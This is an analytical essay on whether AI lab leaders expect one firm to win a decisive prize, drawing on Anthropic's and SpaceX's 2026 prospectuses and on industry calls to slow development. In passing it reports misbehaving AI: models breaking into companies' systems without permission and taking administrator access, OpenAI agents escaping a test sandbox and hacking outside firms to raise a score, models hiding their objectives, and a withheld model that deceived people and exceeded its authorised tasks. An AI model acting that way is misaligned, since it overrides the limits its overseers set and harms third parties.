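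Vague enthusiasm is legally safer, because courts call it puffery and dismiss lawsuits about it on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Garfinkle (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that Anthropic wrote of an "age of miracles". Investors are unlikely to win damages over that phrase if the predicted advances come late.

Forecasts carry more legal risk in an initial public offering than they do once a company is listed. A 1995 US law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Judges may still excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings, so a company going public has good reason to warn investors about every risk its lawyers can identify.

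### AI that builds AI

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries that AI could kill everyone, read the first version closely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. He paraphrases Anthropic as also claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The political commentator P.M. Carpenter, who dislikes the company, similarly writes in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (2026) that Anthropic tells investors recursive development is essential because of its competitors and China.

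If they are right, Anthropic has told investors a weaker version of the third part of the decisive-prize claim. Falling behind can ruin a company even if getting ahead gives nobody a lasting advantage. A car maker that refused to use robots, for example, would have lost to its rivals, but no car maker won a permanent lead by using them. An AI lab's lead would be unrecoverable only if labs that closed the loop later could not catch up.

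In its 2023 pitch, Anthropic told investors that the leading companies would get too far ahead for anyone to catch. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus now warns that Anthropic itself could lose. Both statements could come from the same belief about how AI speeds up research, but lawyers would much prefer the second. Investors can sue a company that promised to win and lost, and a warning that it might lose would make such a suit harder.

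On 2 November, Anthropic added the passage that is most useful for judging belief. It wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules. That threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that passing it would trigger extra safety rules.

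The word "may" protects Anthropic if it never reaches the threshold, but not if it misstated what its estimates showed in November. Shareholders who sued could demand to see those estimates. An executive who wanted to exaggerate AI's progress would have been safer doing it on a podcast, where a plaintiff would usually have to prove intent to deceive. The passage is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe AI is about to speed up their research a great deal, although such news also excites investors.

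Their public statements agree with it. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic listed "closing the loop" as a possible future stage after today's autonomous agents, and said it might increase the risk of humans losing control. Amodei's February estimate of a 15–20% speed-up sounds much less dramatic, but he was describing the speed-up at the time, which was rising quickly.

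None of this shows that Anthropic expects to be the only lab that speeds up. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company wants to turn Claude into millions of autonomous collaborators handling assignments that last for weeks. That is a plan to sell AI labour to as many customers as possible. Anthropic could make a great deal of money from it while OpenAI and Google sold the same thing, and Amodei has predicted such a market.

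The vocabulary of a prospectus is weak evidence of what executives believe. On 29 September the American president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order didn't bind Anthropic, but 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared the company's 10 November version with the previous one and found that it had changed the term in much of the document anyway. Anthropic added a note that it uses the two terms interchangeably. A count of mentions of superintelligence would therefore rise between the two versions even if the executives' beliefs had stayed the same.

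### "Concerns have been raised"

The risk section of Anthropic's October filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus that Facebook (now Meta) published before it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Much of it deals with ordinary business problems, but Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers".

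Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Amodei is much blunter in public, and has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The law offers an explanation for the difference. Nobody can sue Anthropic for reporting the fact that people have raised concerns, but a figure of 10% to 25% would be an opinion, and investors could ask what it was based on. This explanation is simpler than the idea that Amodei inflates the danger, which an outsider would infer from the usual assumption that executives exaggerate on stage and prospectuses contain the sober truth.

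The law also explains why the warning is there. Amodei had talked about the danger for years, and if Anthropic had left it out, shareholders could have complained that the company hid a risk its chief executive took seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company in this position would include the warning 95% of the time if its leaders believed it and 85% of the time if they didn't. Seeing the warning should then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the leaders believe it from 50% to about 53%.

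Anthropic's account of its models' misconduct is no better as evidence. During cybersecurity tests, four models got into real companies' computer systems without permission, and one used a password it had found to gain administrator access. Mills had already reported these incidents from the October version of the prospectus, although 梁 suggests that Anthropic added them on 10 November to replace an abstract warning. At most, Anthropic moved them to the top of its risk factors and said more about them. It had little choice about including them, because American courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened.

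Some of the admissions are harder to explain as legal routine. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. It also wrote that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline", and that the models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Saying that it may be losing the ability to tell whether its product works goes further than the warning any company could give that its product might fail, and it gives customers a reason to hesitate and regulators a reason to step in.

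These admissions make it more likely that Anthropic's leaders are sincerely worried about AI, but they offer little evidence about whether anyone will win a decisive prize. Anthropic came closer to that question when it wrote that AI has "the potential to concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", but it presented this as a harm to society and named no winner.

Anthropic stated its view of AI's value much more boldly. In a sentence that ABC News quotes, it predicted that plentiful AI would soon change the whole world economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet did. Because the sentence begins "We believe", it is an opinion of the kind discussed in *Omnicare*. Anthropic would therefore be liable if its leaders privately disbelieved it, unless a court dismissed it as puffery. They probably believe it, given everything else they have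 said and done. But a comparison with electricity supports only the claim that AGI will be enormously valuable, not that one firm will take most of the value.

### What Anthropic has bought, and what its founders kept

By 10 November Anthropic had signed commitments worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power. According to 梁, $186.2 billion of this was either cancellable or conditional. The remaining $715 billion or so is harder to cancel. Rijo reports that the payments are spread over roughly two decades, so they may be weaker evidence of a bet on a decisive prize than the total suggests.

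Anthropic expected to pay about $70.7 billion for computing in the 12 months after September. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Without further growth, it would have taken in about $68 billion over those 12 months, less than its computing bill. So the commitments show that Anthropic was confident its revenue would keep growing quickly. But a company that expected to share the market with two or three others could have signed the same contracts.

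The filing also helps show whether Amodei was as cautious about buying computing power as he told Patel in February. Mills reports that Anthropic has since admitted underestimating its needs. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and it gave this as the first cause of its $567 million operating loss. His caution was evidently real and expensive, which doesn't fit well with the idea that he thought everything depended on having the best model of 2026, though he has clearly become bolder since.

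Anthropic's founders keep control through a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Counting their other shares, 梁 puts their total at about 61.3% of the votes. Someone who expected the first lab to reach AGI to gain unmatched power would certainly want to control that lab, but founders evidently like control for other reasons too, since Zuckerberg has kept control of Meta, an advertising company.

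Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. Its trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. Founders who saw AGI as an ordinary product would have had less reason to create such a body. However, Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders gave up less control than it first appears.

Very few insiders sold shares in the offering itself. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing holders planned to sell 23,648,646 of the 825 million shares then on offer, just under 3%. They may have been waiting to sell later. Anthropic's agreements with its underwriters release other shares for sale in stages. Up to 1.7 billion become available soon after the company reports its 2026 results, and up to 3 billion around the following spring. American law requires directors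 and senior executives to report their trades within two business days, so outsiders will see which of them sell at the first opportunity. But someone following the Kelly rule might sell most of a large holding without having lost faith.

Outsiders can learn less from the share purchases than they will from the sales. Anthropic's directors and people connected to them expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $303 million of shares. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the offer price, with Google and Nvidia buying $10 billion each. But these companies sell chips, cloud computing or manufacturing to the AI industry, and much of Anthropic's spending goes to suppliers like them. Google could expect to get its $10 billion back through cloud payments, since Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud service.

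### SpaceX's $26.5 trillion market

SpaceX told investors that its businesses could address a market worth $28.5 trillion. AI, mostly software for businesses, made up $26.5 trillion of that, or 93%, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Rockets, satellites and mobile services made up the other $2 trillion or so. If the total is an annual figure, as such estimates usually are, it is more than a fifth of the world's annual output.

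This is a larger number than Altman or Amodei usually mentions, and SpaceX put it in a document that carries legal liability. But SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also tells readers not to give its market data "undue weight" or rely unduly on statements about the size of future markets. It says some of the figures come partly from management's own estimates and beliefs, and lists the possible inaccuracy of the estimates as a risk factor. If the market turned out to be worth only $3 trillion, a shareholder who sued would have to explain why he relied on the larger number despite these warnings.

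An estimate of this kind also covers what all sellers combined might earn. SpaceX could believe the full $26.5 trillion figure and still expect to collect 1% of it. The figure is a claim about AI's value, and it is compatible with dozens of companies sharing the market.

SpaceX's agreement to supply Anthropic with computing power suggests that it would accept such a division. Garfinkle reports that Anthropic's purchases could reach $120.5 billion through 2029. The agreement would be odd if SpaceX thought second place was worthless. But Musk may think xAI has little chance of winning, or he may need the money more than the chips.

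Musk has often described AI as a threat to human survival. In 2014 he told an MIT audience that it was probably the biggest existential threat people faced, and in 2024 he put the chance that it would end humanity at perhaps 10% or 20%, close to Amodei's estimate. SpaceX published its prospectus five months before Anthropic did, yet Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes" in a prospectus. If she is right, the two companies gave investors very different warnings under the same law, even though their leaders express similar fears.

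The difference between the two prospectuses counts slightly against the view that lawyers alone decide what goes into a risk section. But it doesn't show that Musk's warnings are insincere. His private emails about DeepMind, written when he had no AI company of his own to sell, are better evidence of what he fears than a prospectus that also covers rockets and satellite internet. The simplest explanation for the difference is commercial. Anthropic presents itself to customers and recruits as the lab that takes danger seriously, so a prospectus that left out that danger would have looked odd, whereas SpaceX's launch customers don't choose it for its concern about superintelligence.

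### Whether fear sells shares

A cynic would say that Anthropic's warnings are part of its sales pitch, because a product that might destroy humanity must be powerful. Investors who read that Claude can break into computers learn that it is capable as well as dangerous. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share. After publishing many pages of risks, it raised the price to $83, and the shares closed their first day 17% above that price.

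The price rise doesn't show that the warnings helped. Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, which is enough to interest investors without any mention of extinction. The filing's wording is also evidence against the cynical view. If Anthropic were using fear to sell shares, it could have quoted its chief executive's estimate of 10% to 25%, but it wrote "concerns have been raised" instead. Mowshowitz thinks the company was playing down the danger to sound normal. He also complains that Anthropic is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

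The cynical view that risk warnings are really advertising is more plausible for some of Anthropic's warnings than for others. When the company says that its models could help someone build a biological weapon, or that they may soon speed up its research dramatically, it is also telling investors how capable they are. It gets no such benefit from saying that its safeguards have failed, that it misjudged how much computing power it needed, or that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Disclosing that the government has labeled it a national security risk, a decision it is fighting in court, could likewise only put buyers off.

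Unfortunately, the passages that bear on the decisive prize mostly flatter the companies. Anthropic's statement about its internal estimates is the strongest evidence among them, because the company would have trouble defending it in court if no such estimates existed. It supports the view that Anthropic's leaders believe recursive self-improvement is close, but they could believe that and still agree with Amodei that nobody will have much of a moat once AI can build AI.

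## Calls by AI companies to slow down

Since 2023, several leaders of AI labs have asked governments to slow their companies down. These requests seem to go against the companies' interests, but how much we can learn from them about what each speaker believes depends on what that speaker would have lost if everyone had agreed.

### Musk's signature

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 March. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, but he didn't announce the company until July.

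The suspicious reading is that Musk wanted his rivals to pause while he hired. xAI had no model in March and didn't release its first until November, so a six-month pause would have delayed OpenAI without changing xAI's plans.

The kinder reading is that Musk feared AI, as he had been saying since 2014, and started a lab because he expected the other labs to ignore the letter. He had funded OpenAI out of a similar fear of Google. Both readings could be true, since someone who expected a decisive prize and was far behind would have wanted a pause more than anyone.

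Musk therefore gave up nothing by signing, and his signature wasn't a statement against interest. He would have been more convincing if he had announced xAI when he signed and promised to keep to the same limit for as long as the others did.

### From a letter to a draft law

By 2026 the leading labs were asking for a slower pace, which is more surprising because they had more to lose. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and over 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,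 OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not yet offer to give anything up, and Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. They said every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but said in a statement Mowshowitz reproduces that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

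On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come to slow down. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. His only unconditional promise was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Limits on the speed of progress would have to wait until labs across the democratic world agreed to them, and he hoped that authoritarian governments would eventually join. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account Anthropic would give up very little.

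*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. At the end of the month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But by early December the United States had "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier lab. The government could block dangerous training runs and releases, and each lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Anthropic would lose some of the speed its business plan depends on, but the law would slow its American competitors too. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable,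 partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal that day. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Under their proposal, the labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and prove their safeguards before going further. Many people in the industry now expect the decisive prize to come from superintelligence, so limiting superintelligence would also limit the prize. But the limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, so OpenAI was offering to postpone the prize if everyone else did.

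Companies can only share a limit if they measure it the same way. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower scores. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

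Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If he is right, a lab could stay within the limit while making its model far better at AI research, and the lab that relied most on reinforcement learning would give up the least. Publishing the figures was a small sacrifice, since it gave competitors some information about Anthropic's models. But a lab that wanted the talks to fail could also find fault with every measure, so it will matter whether the two companies ever agree on one.

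### Two reasons to want the same law

Every proposal to slow the labs' research depended on others slowing down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the standard explanation, which is that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. An example with invented numbers shows why people with very different beliefs can ask for the same rule.

Suppose labs A and B must each choose whether to race or slow down. In the first case, both expect a decisive prize worth 100. Unless a catastrophe leaves both with nothing, each has an even chance of winning the prize if they move at the same speed, and a lab that races alone is certain to win. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if either lab races and 10% if both slow down.

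In the second case there is no decisive prize and no catastrophe. The labs share a market worth 100, of which A, the leader, has 60. Racing costs each lab 20 and going slowly costs 10. A lab that slows down alone loses sales worth 15 to the other.

| What the labs do | Decisive prize: A gets | Decisive prize: B gets | Shared market: A gets | Shared market: B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
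| Only A slows | 0 | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| Only B slows | 80 | 0 | 55 | 15 |
| Both slow | 45 | 45 | 50 | 30 |

If A believes in the prize, it should race whatever B does, because racing gets it 40 rather than 0 if B races, and 80 rather than 45 if B slows down. B reasons the same way, so they both race and get 40 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had slowed down. Both should therefore welcome a law that forces them both to slow down.

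A market leader that expects no prize should want the same law. It too does better by racing, whatever B does. But it gets 40 if both race and 50 if both slow down, because a joint slowdown lets it spend less on chips without losing customers. A lab's promise to slow down if everyone has to is therefore almost no evidence of whether it believes in the prize.

By slowing down alone, the believer falls from 40 to 0, while the market leader falls only from 40 to 35. So when a lab does slow down alone, an outsider should usually become *less* confident that its leaders expect a decisive prize.

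Fear of catastrophe can reverse this. Suppose A counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 instead of zero, and slowing down alone would cut the risk from 20% to 15%. A's expected result is then −160 if both race and −150 if it slows down alone, so it should slow down even though B would get the prize. An executive who fears AI enough might give up a prize he fully believes in.

The second case also looks like a cartel, since two competitors agree to spend less on improving their products. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. This risk gives an honest executive a good reason to ask for a law, even though he could in principle approach his rivals directly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a market-leading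 lab as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too.

### What the labs have done alone

According to Mowshowitz's reading of its October prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Either kind of lab in the table would have said this, so it doesn't help outsiders tell which kind Anthropic is.

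Five weeks later Anthropic did slow down alone, though not by much. It put off the first stage of training its next models from November to January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models.

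Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on some kinds of task about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025. Someone who thought a narrow lead would decide everything would find that loss very hard to accept, so the delay suggests that Amodei either doesn't think so or is frightened enough to accept it anyway.

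The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back much less. Parekh cites Reuters' observation that it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic can still use its previous model while it waits. If the new model would make research 20% faster (an invented figure), Anthropic would lose about 3 days of progress during a 14-day wait and 18 days during a 90-day wait. Anthropic has accepted the shorter wait on its own, but wants the longer one to apply to its competitors too.

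Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They had fallen below the offer price the week before, and one day's trading can have many causes, but there is no sign that the announcement left Anthropic worse off.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. David Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, had complained in September in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". But by Mowshowitz's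 count, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand, so delaying the IPO would have been a gesture of restraint that probably wouldn't have slowed its research for some time.

OpenAI has also slowed some of its own work. Altman said the July hacking incident forced the company to pause training, Axios reports. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers didn't wait long for a replacement. A company with no fear of superintelligence might also have held GPT-6.1 Astra back, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

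A lab that withholds a model from customers loses revenue but may still use the model for its own research. If self-improving AI leads to the decisive prize, a believer would give up public releases first and internal use last. Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait are therefore more informative than either company's withheld releases, because they slow the work a believer would most want to protect.

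### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies get the rules that suit them. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that don't work for the many small custom models businesses use. If complying cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half.

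Whether small companies would have to pay depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's risk assessments would apply when a company trains a new frontier model or starts using one internally, so a firm that adapts a small model for an insurer would probably be exempt. According to Lawfare, he had also stressed in earlier writing that regulation should spare companies that aren't at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks differently, noting that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. That may be a good reason to regulate small models, but doing so would make Sacks's complaint about costs more accurate.

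The best reply to Sacks is that parts of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic. A company trying to capture its regulator would want one mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. OpenAI asked the White House for something like that override in 2025. Amodei, by contrast, wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he says companies that obey the new law should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

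Sacks still has a point about newcomers, because a start-up that wanted to compete with Anthropic would have to pay for audits and evaluators before it had much revenue. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. That matches the market leader in the table, which would gain from a joint slowdown even if it didn't believe in any prize.

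Karpf supports regulation. Noah (2026) does too, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. In September Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks. Amodei's November plan partly meets that objection, because it would make the evaluators compulsory and let the government block training.

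### Staff who left, and one who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay. He had spent three years working on the early stages of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril".

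Coxon gave up a very well-paid career when he left the AI industry, about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He had joined the company only that year. Start-ups commonly give new employees no shares until they have worked for twelve months, so he may have forfeited his whole stake, though nobody has reported what he owned. He gained public attention, which would be useful if he wanted to campaign or write, but that seems too small a benefit to explain his leaving if he didn't believe what he was saying.

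Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He still worked there, and presumably had shares whose value such a remark could reduce.

Some sceptics suggested that the episode was a stunt to promote the share sale. State of AI replies that no bank selling the shares would want a senior researcher to say publicly, weeks before the sale, that the company has no plan. This reply is persuasive, particularly because Anthropic's lawyers were then drafting a prospectus with wording as cautious as "concerns have been raised".

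Coxon and Hubinger spoke about danger, and neither said the first lab to build superintelligence would keep its lead. Their testimony makes it more likely that people at Anthropic sincerely expect AI to improve itself, since both had worked with those people and had little to gain by flattering them. Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work at Anthropic is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. His colleagues evidently worry about falling behind, but they would worry about that in an ordinary market too.
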